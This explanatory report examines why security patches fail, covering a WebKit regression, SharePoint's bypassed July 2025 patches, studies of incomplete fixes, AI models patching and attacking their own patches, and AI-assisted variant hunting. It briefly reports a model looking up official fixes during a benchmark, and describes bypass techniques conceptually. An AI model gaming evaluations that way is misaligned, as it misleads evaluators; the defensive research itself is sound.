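### Safari and the fix that came undone

WebKit, the engine behind Safari, frees an object when its count of references to that object falls to zero. Code that takes a counted reference adds one to the count. Code can also use a raw pointer, which holds the object's address but does not affect the count. A raw pointer is safe only if something else is certain to keep the object in memory.

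The object in this case records a page's state so that the browser can restore it when someone presses the Back button. In 2013 Glazunov reported that WebKit read this record through a raw pointer. During the read, JavaScript on the page could run and replace the record with a new one. The old record's reference count then fell to zero, and WebKit freed the record but kept reading its memory.

The developers did almost everything right. They switched all the code that read the record to counted references, including a function that Glazunov's report had not used, which handles navigation within a single page. They explained the problem in the change notes and added a test. Further changes stopped the page's JavaScript from running while WebKit read the record.

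Stone (2022) traced how the fix was undone. In October 2016, a developer reworking WebKit's error handling also tidied up some nearby code, which left the function that supplies the record returning a raw pointer. That change alone did not bring the bug back. But in December, someone revising another part of WebKit saw that nothing passed a counted reference to the function for moving within a page any more, and switched that function to a raw pointer as well. The note on the change reads, "No one was passing ownership." This was true only because of the October change. The two changes together touched 135 files and added or deleted almost 4,800 lines, and Stone doubts that any reviewer could have worked out the security implications of each one.

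The 2013 test did not catch the mistake. It followed the route in Glazunov's report, which was still safe, partly because the page's JavaScript could no longer run during reading. The 2022 bug takes the other route. Pressing Back makes the browser scroll to another part of the same page, which can move the cursor out of a text box. The page's JavaScript can run when the cursor leaves the box and replace the record. When Stone ran WebKit's 80 tests for this area, only five used the function.

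The reintroduced vulnerability lasted five years, until Apple fixed it in January 2022 by restoring the counted reference. Stone does not know how long attackers used it during that time, and sees no easy answer to what the developers should have done differently. A test for the second route might have caught the regression, but to write one in 2013 they would have had to think of an attack that nobody had reported, against code they had just fixed.

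### SharePoint and the extra slash

Many organisations run SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents internally, on their own servers. At the Pwn2Own hacking competition in May 2025, a team from Viettel Cyber Security combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server without logging in. Microsoft patched both on 8 July. Kaspersky's *ToolShell* explains why neither patch was enough.

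The first flaw let an attacker skip the login. A web request can state which page the visitor came from, and the sender can put anything there. SharePoint required no login if a request listed the sign-out page, presumably so that people could still load that page's images and scripts after signing out. The patch blocked such requests if the requested address ended in "ToolPane.aspx", the page that the attack used. Kaspersky got past this check by adding a slash to the end of the address, and SharePoint still delivered the same page.

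The second flaw let the attacker run code. SharePoint could rebuild objects from data in a request, which is dangerous because an attacker can use some types of object to run commands on the server. A validator was supposed to allow only permitted types, but attackers got past it by putting the forbidden object inside a list. The July patch marked as unsafe only the SharePoint component through which the attack delivered its data, and left the validator unchanged. The marking took effect only if an administrator ran a separate configuration tool, a step that Microsoft's guidance for the flaw did not mention. On Kaspersky's test server, which had the July update, the whole attack still worked once the slash was added.

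Reports of attacks began on 18 July, according to Trend Micro's *Proactive Security Insights for SharePoint Attacks (CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771)*. Microsoft acknowledged that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update" (The Hacker News, 2025) and began releasing emergency patches on 20 July. SharePoint now accepts the claim about the sign-out page only for a list of about a dozen addresses, which administrators can extend. The validator also properly checks object types, whichever component delivers the objects, and administrators don't have to run anything extra.

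The attackers may not have needed the slash. Kaspersky captured a request that used the original flaws, and its own researchers made the change that got the request past the patch. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-53770* adds that Microsoft did not believe anyone had exploited the new way around the login. Some victims may therefore not have installed the July update. Either way, the emergency patch came too late for servers that attackers had already entered. The attackers had stolen the cryptographic keys that SharePoint uses to recognise genuine requests, and could use them to return after the patch unless administrators changed the keys.

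Kaspersky (2025) argues that the history began earlier, with a vulnerability that Microsoft patched in 2020. The exploits for the 2020 and 2025 bugs are almost identical, except that the 2020 exploit does not put the forbidden object inside a list. Kaspersky concludes that the emergency patch fixed what the 2020 patch had attempted to fix. The similarity is good evidence that the two bugs have the same root cause, and it suggests that an attacker who knew the old exploit had little new to work out. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft should have seen the gap in 2020, since nobody is known to have exploited it for five years.

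### Patches that state a rule for every input

In five of the six cases, the last patch relies on a condition that every input must meet, regardless of its sender or purpose.

| Case | How earlier fixes failed | Rule in the last patch |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Each blocked single routes, and one did not block even the route it was meant for | None. Microsoft patched one bug at a time |
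| Windows splwow64 | The 2019 patch missed the same mistake in nearby code. The June 2020 patch changed what attackers had to send but did not limit it | Every copy stays inside the message's buffer |
| Chrome's V8 | The first patch blocked one route. The second added a new bug | V8 uses the risky method only for whole-number starts and finite steps, and a verifier compares the result with a cautious estimate |
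| FreeType | The check came after the numbers had been shortened, which left a second route open | The width and height in the file are at most 32,767 |
| Safari's WebKit | Later changes undid a complete patch | Code that uses a page's saved state holds a counted reference to it |
| SharePoint | Both July patches blocked only the route in the demonstrated attack | Only listed addresses can skip the login, and every object's type is on the permitted list |

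The theatre's ticket form shows why such rules are easier to trust. To judge a patch that rejects −1, a reviewer has to imagine every other harmful order. If the patch instead accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 20, the reviewer just has to check whether any order within those limits does harm. The splwow64 rule likewise doesn't require anyone to foresee what an attacker might send, because any copy that stays inside the message's buffer leaves the rest of the program's memory alone.

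A rule still has to be applied to the right data. FreeType's 2014 patch had the same numerical limit as the 2020 one, but it failed because it checked the numbers after FreeType had changed them. SharePoint had an allowlist of types before July 2025, but its validator did not properly check the contents of lists. In both cases, a reviewer could have read the rule, agreed with it, and missed that some inputs bypassed it. WebKit's rule was sound and covered every route, but it lasted only as long as the developers working on that code knew why it was there.

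Rules like these also catch some harmless inputs. FreeType now rejects even legitimate images that are 40,000 pixels wide, and V8 uses its cautious method for some loops that would never have produced NaN. A company patching a bug in a hurry may prefer a narrow check because it is less likely to break something for customers. That concern is reasonable when the software runs on hundreds of millions of computers, so a narrow patch is not always careless. Microsoft could have released its narrow checks for SharePoint on 8 July and general ones a few weeks later, although attackers would have had those weeks to study the changes.

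These six cases can't show how often patches fail, since each is well known because a fix failed. They also don't show which kind of failure is most common. Project Zero's researchers wrote most of the detailed accounts, so the cases lean towards browsers and operating systems.

The cases are weaker evidence for general rules than they appear in the table. Many other narrow patches may have held because the code had only one route to the bug, or because nobody looked for another. The last patch in each row looks complete partly because nobody has publicly broken it yet. If Kaspersky is right about SharePoint, the same table drawn up in 2024 could have listed the 2020 patch as a success.

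## What collections of patches show about failed fixes

To learn how often fixes fail, researchers have to start with a large collection of patches and find out which of them held.

### Follow-up patches in open-source software

The usual figure for failed fixes, 12%, comes from Li and Paxson (2017), *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. They collected the patches for 3,094 open-source vulnerabilities that came to light between 2005 and 2016. They then searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the vulnerability's CVE identifier or the original patch, since these might mean that the developers had needed to return to the fix. They did not test the patches themselves.

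About 22% of the vulnerabilities had more than one patch. Li and Paxson set aside 242 of them because each one's patches had all arrived within a day, which suggested that the developers had split one fix into parts. That left 440 vulnerabilities.

They picked 50 of the 440 at random and read the patches. In 26 cases, the first patch had not fully fixed the vulnerability, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. In the other 11, the later changes were harmless additions such as tests and documentation. If the other 390 are similar, the first patch was incomplete for about 7% of all the vulnerabilities and introduced a new error for about 5%.

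The 12% is the sum of these two figures, so it counts the cases with both problems twice. Counting them once gives 11%. Later papers have also described these figures imprecisely. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the 12% as the share of security fixes that are incomplete, although its definition of "incomplete" includes fixes that add a defect. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes the 5% as patches that introduced new vulnerabilities, but Li and Paxson counted any new error, whether or not it affected security.

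7% is the better estimate of how often a patch leaves the original vulnerability partly open, but it depends on 26 cases out of 50. Another random sample could easily have given anything from 5% to 9%.

The true share of incomplete patches is probably higher. Li and Paxson could find a follow-up patch only if its description mentioned the first one. FreeType's two patches, six years apart, would count only if the second referred to the first. The typical incomplete patch in their sample took half a year to correct, and the data stop at the end of 2016, so many of that year's incomplete patches would not yet have been corrected. The method also misses gaps that nobody has noticed.

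An older study, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), found a higher rate among bugs of all kinds. It examined fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. Bugs that depend on the timing of several tasks running at once were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong.

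This doesn't mean security patches are more reliable than other fixes, because Li and Paxson counted only failures with a follow-up patch they could trace. They say the comparison is undecided.

Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. That fits the history of the Safari bug, where people tidying up the code did not know why a safeguard was there. But the figure only suggests that unfamiliarity with the code leads to wrong fixes, because newcomers may also write many of the correct ones.

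### How fixes fail in the Linux kernel

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller set of 26 failed fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They found these by searching 17 vulnerability databases, bug trackers and mailing lists for records of kernel flaws containing the words "incomplete" or "incorrect". They published in November 2025 but had finished the work by August 2022. In 11 of the 26 cases, the first patch left part of the defect unfixed. In the other 15, it was wrong or added a defect. Developers corrected most of the 26 within 50 to 200 days.

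The researchers sort the causes of failed fixes into three kinds. One is that the crash misled the developers. In one case, the kernel crashed because it followed an empty pointer, and the first patch tried to handle the pointer but did not solve the problem. The patch that worked added a lock, which stops two tasks from using the same data at once.

In other cases the developers understood the cause but overlooked similar modules. One patch fixed a flaw in several of the kernel's filesystems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

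Developers also made new mistakes while writing fixes. One patch was supposed to clear two unused fields so that they would not leak whatever was in memory. Because of a typing error, it cleared the first field twice and never cleared the second, and nobody corrected this for 1,564 days.

The 26 cases are useful examples of how fixes fail, but they are weak evidence of how often. The kernel had more than 2,650 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers at the time. If its patches fail as often as Li and Paxson estimated, there should be about 300 failed fixes, so the keyword search probably found fewer than a tenth of them. It would miss any follow-up patch whose author did not describe the earlier one as incomplete or incorrect. The labels aren't fully reliable either, since Liu and colleagues found one fix recorded as incomplete that was actually incorrect.

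The paper also reports that failed fixes have become rarer since 2010 and that developers now discover them sooner. Both trends could come from how the data were gathered. A 2020 patch whose flaw took four years to surface could not appear in a collection that ended in 2022, so the recent cases were bound to be few and quickly corrected.

Liu and colleagues searched for failed fixes that nobody had labelled. They used a program to reduce each of the patches for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities to the pattern of its changes, then picked out the patches that made the same change in many similar modules. Checking these by hand, they found two cases where the developers had missed a module.

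The first was a 2017 flaw that developers had fixed for 12 types of processor. The kernel gained support for another type, NDS32, in 2018, and its developers copied older code that lacked the fix. So the 2017 patch was complete when it came out. The second was a patch that corrected a length check in several drivers for digital television receivers but left nearby drivers with a wrong check or none. That patch was incomplete, but the kernel's maintainers had already fixed the other drivers without announcing a vulnerability.

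Two finds among 1,615 don't show that the other patches are complete, because the method detects only one of the three kinds of mistake.

### Attacking patches written by AI

Researchers who study AI-written patches can have a model write a patch and attack it the same day, rather than wait years for a follow-up.

The usual test of a patch is whether the proof of concept still works and whether the program still passes its existing tests. In 2025, models struggled to pass even this test. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) tested twelve models on 23 vulnerabilities in Python software, and the best fixed five, according to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026). Newer models do far better, but the test is weak. *PatchBench* (2026) points out that testing with one crashing input can't distinguish a robust fix from a guard that happens to block that input, such as the theatre's patch against orders for −1 tickets.

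*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent wrote a working exploit, and another changed the program until the exploit failed. The first agent then tried to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program, and succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs.

A program separate from both agents ran every exploit and judged the results. It stopped the attacking agent from weakening the software and the patching agent from deleting exploits. It also treated crashes and timeouts in the test equipment as inconclusive. Otherwise, a patch that broke the build would look like a success because the exploit would no longer run.

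The program did not check how different each new exploit was from the last, so some may be the same attack written in another form. Such repeats still show that the patch was not correct in Project Zero's sense, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model had overlooked similar code elsewhere.

The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. With models from three other companies, a second attack succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. Each model attacked its own patches, so a low rate can mean either good patches or a weak attacker, and the rates can't be used to rank the models as patch writers. GLM 5.2 broke its own patches most often and also finished with the most complete ones, because it had to repair each gap it found.

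The researchers also hand-wrote 324 attacks that the official patches block, and kept them from the agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 patched each program once, knowing only the kind of mistake and where it was, its patches blocked an average of 78% of these attacks per vulnerability, and all of them for 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities. Repeated rounds of attack and repair raised the average to 85% and the number of vulnerabilities with every attack blocked to 76, but also raised the cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09.

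Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the same attacks against patches from an existing repair system, LoopRepair. It produced patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, and each patch had passed the system's own check on a single crashing input. Of the 29 patches the researchers could score, 10 blocked every hand-written attack and 13 blocked none.

A proof-of-concept exploit can make a patch worse. One of the 101 vulnerabilities let a malicious archive write files outside the folder chosen for them. Without an exploit, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a patch that blocked four of the five hand-written attacks. When given an exploit, it fixed only the route that the exploit used, and its patch blocked one of the five. The mistake resembles that of the kernel developers who were misled by a crash, but this is a single case, and on average the exploits helped slightly.

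### Passing the developers' own tests

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used such tests to judge AI-generated patches for 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. The models did not have access to the tests.

| Model | Patches that stop the proof of concept | Patches that pass the developers' test |
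|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the developers' test. Showing a model the proof of concept mostly helped it write patches that stopped that proof of concept. On the 62 Go bugs, where the proof of concept was readable code, showing it to Sonnet 4.0 led to 16 more patches that stopped it, but only four more that passed the developers' test.

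A patch can fail the developers' tests even though it stops a crash, so these results don't show that a third of the patches left a vulnerability open. Le and colleagues describe a bug in PHP, a language for websites, in a function that lists the values between two limits. The function crashed if one limit was an empty list. A cautious patch can stop the crash by rejecting the limits unless both are text. But PHP is supposed to accept a number with a piece of text, such as 9.9 and "0", so this patch rejects valid input and fails the developers' test.

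Studies of ordinary bugs have the same difficulty. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 AI patches that had passed a popular benchmark, generating inputs on which each patch might behave differently from the developers' patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews the study's counts. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches, while the generated inputs revealed 260 that behaved differently. The researchers checked 77 of those 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

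Errors can also make AI patches look better than they are. In trial runs, Le and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 look up the official fix for one bug on the web and, for another, find a nearly identical fix in the project's history. They blocked both routes for the main experiments, but nobody can remove what a model memorized in training. All these bugs are old and public, so models may do worse on new ones.

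### Official patches under the same attacks

Iranmanesh and colleagues also looked for attacks that the official patches did not stop, and found at least one for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities.

One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that had the same kind of archive flaw. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path begins with the path of the chosen folder. But if the chosen folder is "/tmp/x/target", a file meant for the neighbouring folder "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" passes the check, because its path also begins with "/tmp/x/target". The developers corrected this more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

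The researchers could determine what later happened to 23 such gaps. Developers had eventually closed 14 of them, typically after about two years, which is good evidence that most of those 14 mattered. The other nine were still open in August 2026. Some of these may be harmless in practice, because the attack calls a library directly, which an outsider might not be able to do.

AI patches sometimes cover what the official ones miss. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked an average of 42% of these extra attacks in a single attempt, and 62% after the rounds of attack and repair. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw disclosed in 2023 in Apache InLong, a system for moving data. Some models asked to fix it also protected a second, previously unknown route with the same root cause. InLong's developers patched that route in June 2026. Three other official patches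 in the study did not stop even the original proof of concept.

The official patches blocked 83% of the 390 hand-written attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5's patches blocked about 66% after one attempt and 77% after the extra rounds. After the same rounds, GLM 5.2's patches blocked an average of 92% of the attacks that the official patches stop and 80% of those they miss, so they may be about as complete as the official ones. These results depend on which attacks the researchers thought to write.

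### Why the failure rates differ

| Source | Patches examined | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Fixes for all kinds of bug in four operating systems | The fix was wrong and affected users | 15–24% |
| Li and Paxson | Official patches for 3,094 vulnerabilities | A traceable later patch had to finish the job | About 7% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Official patches for 101 vulnerabilities | The researchers found an attack that still worked | 40% |
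| Iranmanesh and colleagues | AI patches for the same 101 | The model got past its own patch | 31–47% |
| Le and colleagues | Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the proof of concept | The patch failed the developers' test | 33% |

The gap between 7% and 40% for official patches is mostly due to how hard people looked. Li and Paxson counted failures that developers had noticed and recorded, while Iranmanesh and colleagues looked for new ones. The second group also kept only vulnerabilities they could reproduce, so their 101 are not a random sample. Many of the Java ones involve file paths or text that an attacker can write in many ways, which probably makes a narrow patch easier to get around.

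The 40% for official patches and the 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show that people and models do equally well. People wrote the attacks on the official patches, while the model attacked its own patches and stopped after at most four rounds. A fair comparison would need the same attackers to put the same effort into both, preferably with new vulnerabilities whose official patches the models could not have seen.

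## Searching for variants and removing whole classes of bug

A developer who fixes one bug can search the code for its variants before an attacker does. The developer can also change the program so that attackers gain nothing from that kind of bug, however many remain. Browser makers now do both, and AI has made the search much easier.

### From one bug to a search

Suppose the theatre's ticket scanners run a program written in C. The barcode on each ticket gives the length of the customer's name, then the name itself. The scanner sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name and copies in as many bytes as the barcode specifies. Somebody prints a ticket that gives the length as 500, and the scanner writes 436 bytes past the end of that memory and crashes.

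Variant analysis starts with the root cause, which Stone considers a prerequisite for the later steps. Here, the root cause is that the scanner uses a length from an untrusted source without checking it. "The name was too long" describes only this ticket, but the developer can turn the root cause into a pattern to look for elsewhere: an unchecked number from outside the program sets the size of a memory copy.

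C programs usually copy memory with a function called memcpy. Searching for every use of it would return many harmless copies, and *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a search term that is too broad on its own. But a pattern that follows the original code too closely misses the same mistake behind a differently named function. So the developer writes a query that looks for a path from a number on the barcode to the size of a copy, and ignores any path where the same function first compares the number with a limit.

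Suppose the barcode has four more fields, and the scanner sets aside 64 bytes for each:

| Field | What the program does with the length | Does the query report it? | Is it vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Uses it immediately | Yes | Yes |
| Date | Rejects anything over 64, then uses it | No | No |
| Show title | Uses it immediately, but code in another file has already rejected long titles | Yes | No |
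| Discount code | Rejects anything over 64, but accepts −1 | No | Yes |

The query correctly flags the seat, wrongly flags the show title, and misses the discount code, which is a variant. A size of −1 passes the check because it is less than 64, but memcpy treats every size as a positive number and reads −1 as an enormous one. The developer can improve the query by making it ignore a path only if the program checks both the minimum and the maximum. Apple's developers made a similar mistake when fixing a bug in an iPhone graphics component. According to Stone, they set a maximum size but no minimum, and attackers later exploited a variant.

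The developer then checks each hit by printing one ticket with an overlong seat and another with an overlong title. The scanner crashes on the seat but rejects the title.

Finally, the developer checks the proposed patch against the root cause. A patch that limits only the length of the name would leave the seat and discount code fields vulnerable. A better patch sends every field through one function that accepts only lengths from 0 to 64. Stone encourages vendors to let whoever reported the bug check the planned patch too.

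Wu and colleagues at IBM automate part of this check. Their system runs the proof of concept on the patched program, where it must fail, then removes the patch and runs it again, and this time it must work. The second run helps rule out a faulty test setup as the reason for the first failure. But a test with a single proof of concept can't show that a patch is complete.

That gap matters because developers increasingly ask AI to write the patch as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex vulnerabilities to patch. The models often covered only some of the vulnerable paths. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reports a success rate of 26%, counting only full fixes that did not materially change how the program behaved. Wheeler also describes a critical review,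 which found that some of the study's prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test. The reviewers calculated that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit, but this is a much weaker test than a full fix, so both figures can be right.

### Queries, copied code and fuzzers

CodeQL, a widely used search tool, stores a program's structure in a database that developers can search with queries like the one for the ticket scanners. Such tools can search a large program quickly, but someone has to write each query first. People then have to sort the real bugs from the false alarms, which Wu and colleagues describe as a major reason developers avoid these tools.

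Other tools look for copied code. Two early ones, ReDeBug and VUDDY, found unpatched copies of known vulnerable code across large collections of software. This approach suits cases like the Linux code for NDS32 processors, where developers had copied older code that lacked a fix. It works less well when two teams make the same mistake independently.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, give an example from two programs for training AI models. LLaMA-Factory let a user choose a file of extra model weights and opened it with a function that can run code hidden in the file. ms-swift had the same flaw, but instead of calling the loading code directly, it put the user's choice into a command and had the operating system run it. A tool that follows function calls from the user's choice to the dangerous function would stop at the command, and a tool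 that compares code would find little similarity between the two programs.

Fuzzers can help, but one that missed the original bug will probably miss its variants unless developers adjust it. Stone recommends working out why the fuzzer missed the bug. It may never have used the relevant feature, as with Google's fuzzer for Internet Explorer, or the bug may have produced no visible failure. For memory bugs, developers can fix the second problem with AddressSanitizer, which reports an error when a program misuses memory.

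Many other bugs set off no such alarm. When SharePoint let an attacker in without a login, it delivered the page normally. In bugs of this sort, software breaks unstated rules that it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

In 2024 Google tested whether a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could do variant analysis on real software. Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind built a system called Big Sleep that let the model read code and run programs. Project Zero chose variant analysis because a known bug gives the model a definite theory to start from, that there is probably a similar bug nearby.

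The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and discarded the trivial ones. For each remaining change, the team gave the model the developers' description and the changed lines, and asked it to find related problems that were still unfixed.

One search found a serious bug in SQLite, which numbers the columns of a table but uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list. It did not allow for −1, so it wrote to position −2, before the start of the list. A single short database query could trigger this. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

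The model first suspected the code in the recent change, but the test supplied with that change needed a feature missing from its copy of SQLite. It looked for another way to run the suspect code, and the program crashed in a different function, which is how it found the bug. The team calls the bug "only loosely related" to the change, so by a strict definition it may not have been a variant. The team adds that such finds are common in variant analysis, since understanding one bug often leads a researcher to others.

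The team then tried to find the same bug with AFL, a well-known fuzzer, and failed after 150 CPU-hours. That isn't a very long search, since a server with 96 processors could do it in under two hours. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes produce queries that SQLite rejects. SQLite's existing fuzzers had missed the bug because one ran without the relevant feature and another contained an older version of the function that did not have the bug. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The trial therefore showed that a model could find such bugs, but not that it was the best way to find them.

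### AI variant searches in 2026

Wu and colleagues have since automated variant analysis on a much larger scale. They started with 19,325 high-severity vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026 and identified the code changes that fixed 2,710 of them. They made 1,033 search rules from these. They based one rule on 13 vulnerabilities in different Python projects, all of which passed text from outside the program to a function that runs system commands.

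Each rule has to describe the dangerous operation as it was before the fix. This can be difficult because a patch often adds a check some distance away from that operation. A rule that copied the added lines would find code that is already safe.

An ordinary program first searched 15 projects for code that matched the rules and found about 745,000 matches. Filters that needed little computing reduced these to 293,000. AI models, mostly the small GPT-5 mini, then examined the matches in small batches, along with the surrounding code. Most matches were harmless. In a sample of 979 matches from the rules that produced the most, the model dismissed 814.

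Scans of 14 projects left 2,933 findings. The system then tried to trigger each one in a running program and obtained evidence, such as a crash, for 644. It could not always set up a suitable test, so the other findings aren't all false. Not all 644 are exploitable, since a crash is weaker evidence than a working exploit.

To find out how many bugs the method misses, the researchers ran it on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which developers had since fixed 64 known vulnerabilities. They compared it with three general AI bug-hunting systems:

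| System | Model | Known vulnerabilities found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' rules | GPT-5 mini | 33 |
| OpenAI's security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |

A small model with a list of old mistakes did better than larger models without one. It also reported more findings, 103 against 52 for OpenAI's scanner and at most 26 for the others, which gave it more chances to match a known bug. Even after the researchers added a second model's results, the rules missed eight vulnerabilities that the general systems found. Another 21 of the 64 went undetected by every system. The rules cover only recurring mistakes that are visible near a particular function call, so they help little with unusual design flaws.

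Dong and colleagues took eight known vulnerabilities in software for building and running AI models and, starting from one at a time, looked for variants in 20 other projects. Their system reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. These searches and a separate case study uncovered more than 20 new vulnerabilities, and developers have acknowledged 11 of them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found slightly more real variants from the same starting points but processed over seven times as much text.

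Browser makers have reported much larger totals. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that gives AI models every published Chrome vulnerability and the code's full change history. Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That total includes bugs from every source, and Google does not say how many were variants.

Google also has AI systems check changes to Chrome every day, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. One aim is to detect small changes that make distant code unsafe. Developers brought back the Safari bug in 2016 through this kind of change.

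Mozilla used an AI model to find bugs without starting from old ones. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla mostly pointed the model at a file, told it that there was a bug in that part of the code, and had it build a test to prove it. Some of the bugs still repeated familiar mistakes. For example, a web page could overflow a 16-bit number by creating a table with more than 65,535 rows, much as a font could in FreeType. Fuzzers had missed the table bug for years.

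The results from wolfSSL suggest that developers still need variant analysis, at least with cheaper models, even if a model can find hundreds of bugs without hints. A vendor also has to decide whether a patch is complete before releasing it, and searching from the root cause of the patched bug is a more direct way to check this than searching the whole program.

### How much to publish about a fix

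Attackers can start from a patch too. Chrome's code is public, and a fix typically takes weeks to get from the main code to most users. During that time, an attacker who reads the fix can exploit the original bug and look for variants that the fix missed. Google is trying two security releases a week to shorten the delay. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass.

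In May 2026, people on oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, debated whether developers should also publish less. In *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, Shephard (2026) reported using language models to find real vulnerabilities from bug records, code reviews and advisories. Detailed reasoning about how someone might exploit a bug, or about risky code nearby, stays useful to attackers after the fix. Shephard suggested that developers publish a bug's impact and advice for fixing it, but keep deeper analysis in restricted channels.

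A related argument was already under way on the list. In late April, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) had described a seemingly endless stream of reports from researchers using language models. Projects often keep such reports secret until a patch is ready, a practice called an embargo. Stanley was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any bug a model had found, and to stop embargoing those bugs. In a follow-up, Stanley explained that handling every report privately was overwhelming the people who coordinate fixes.

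Tarreau (2026) replied, "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while developers wait. Tarreau releases fixes immediately but removes unneeded details from the change descriptions. Coopersmith (2026) added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree about embargoes.

Linux developers were leaving out such details before AI search became common. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, Greg KH (2022) explained that the kernel team prefers to publish the fix first and tell people afterwards that it fixed a security issue.

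Perez (2026), writing from an address at Debian, a version of Linux, objected that stripped descriptions also hide security fixes from people who build on the software. These people can't examine every change in every project, so they miss some fixes. Obenour (2026) expected the original developers to tell everyone to install the next release, but argued that waiting for one is no longer safe. People therefore have to read individual changes, which is harder when the descriptions don't mention security.

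Greg KH (2026) expected Europe's Cyber Resilience Act to help by requiring projects to report their security fixes. Manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026, and he expected a "real flood" when duties for organisations that support open-source projects begin in December 2027. That may be too optimistic, because the law requires reports of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, not of every bug that developers fix.

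ROI AI, a company whose email domain Shephard also uses, defended private reports. It argued that publishing a report puts developers under time pressure and helps attackers, and that there was little evidence of different people reporting the same bugs (ROI AI, 2026). Another reply in the thread warned that if a criminal also finds the bug, attacks may begin while the developers are still keeping it secret.

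*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a later experiment relevant to how often two searchers find the same bug. The company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by a single model.

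This is evidence against assuming that everyone with a language model already knows about a bug. It is less reassuring than it looks, though. Tarreau's argument was about persistence, and a determined attacker can run even a small model many times. Two people who start from the same patch will also probably find more of the same bugs than two models that search a whole program. And if each model finds mostly different issues, there are probably many more that none has found.

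Removing the description of a fix probably does more harm than good. The changed code is still public, and a capable model may work out the vulnerability from that alone. Developers, however, lose the explanation they need to search for variants and to avoid undoing the fix later. WebKit's developers undid a fix even with the original explanation available. Researchers could test how much the description helps a model by giving it the same patches with and without their descriptions and comparing the variants it finds.

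A proof of concept saves an attacker work, and most users don't need it. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), asks researchers to provide one privately and to propose a patch wherever possible.

### Making a class of bug useless

Searching never proves that no variants are left. Developers can avoid depending on the search by changing what happens when someone triggers the bug.

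Several researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox in a similar way, by altering JavaScript prototypes. A prototype is a template shared by many objects that supplies any property an object lacks, so altering it can change how all those objects behave. The researchers used this to interfere with Firefox's privileged main process. Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes by default, so that code could no longer alter them, rather than fixing each route separately.

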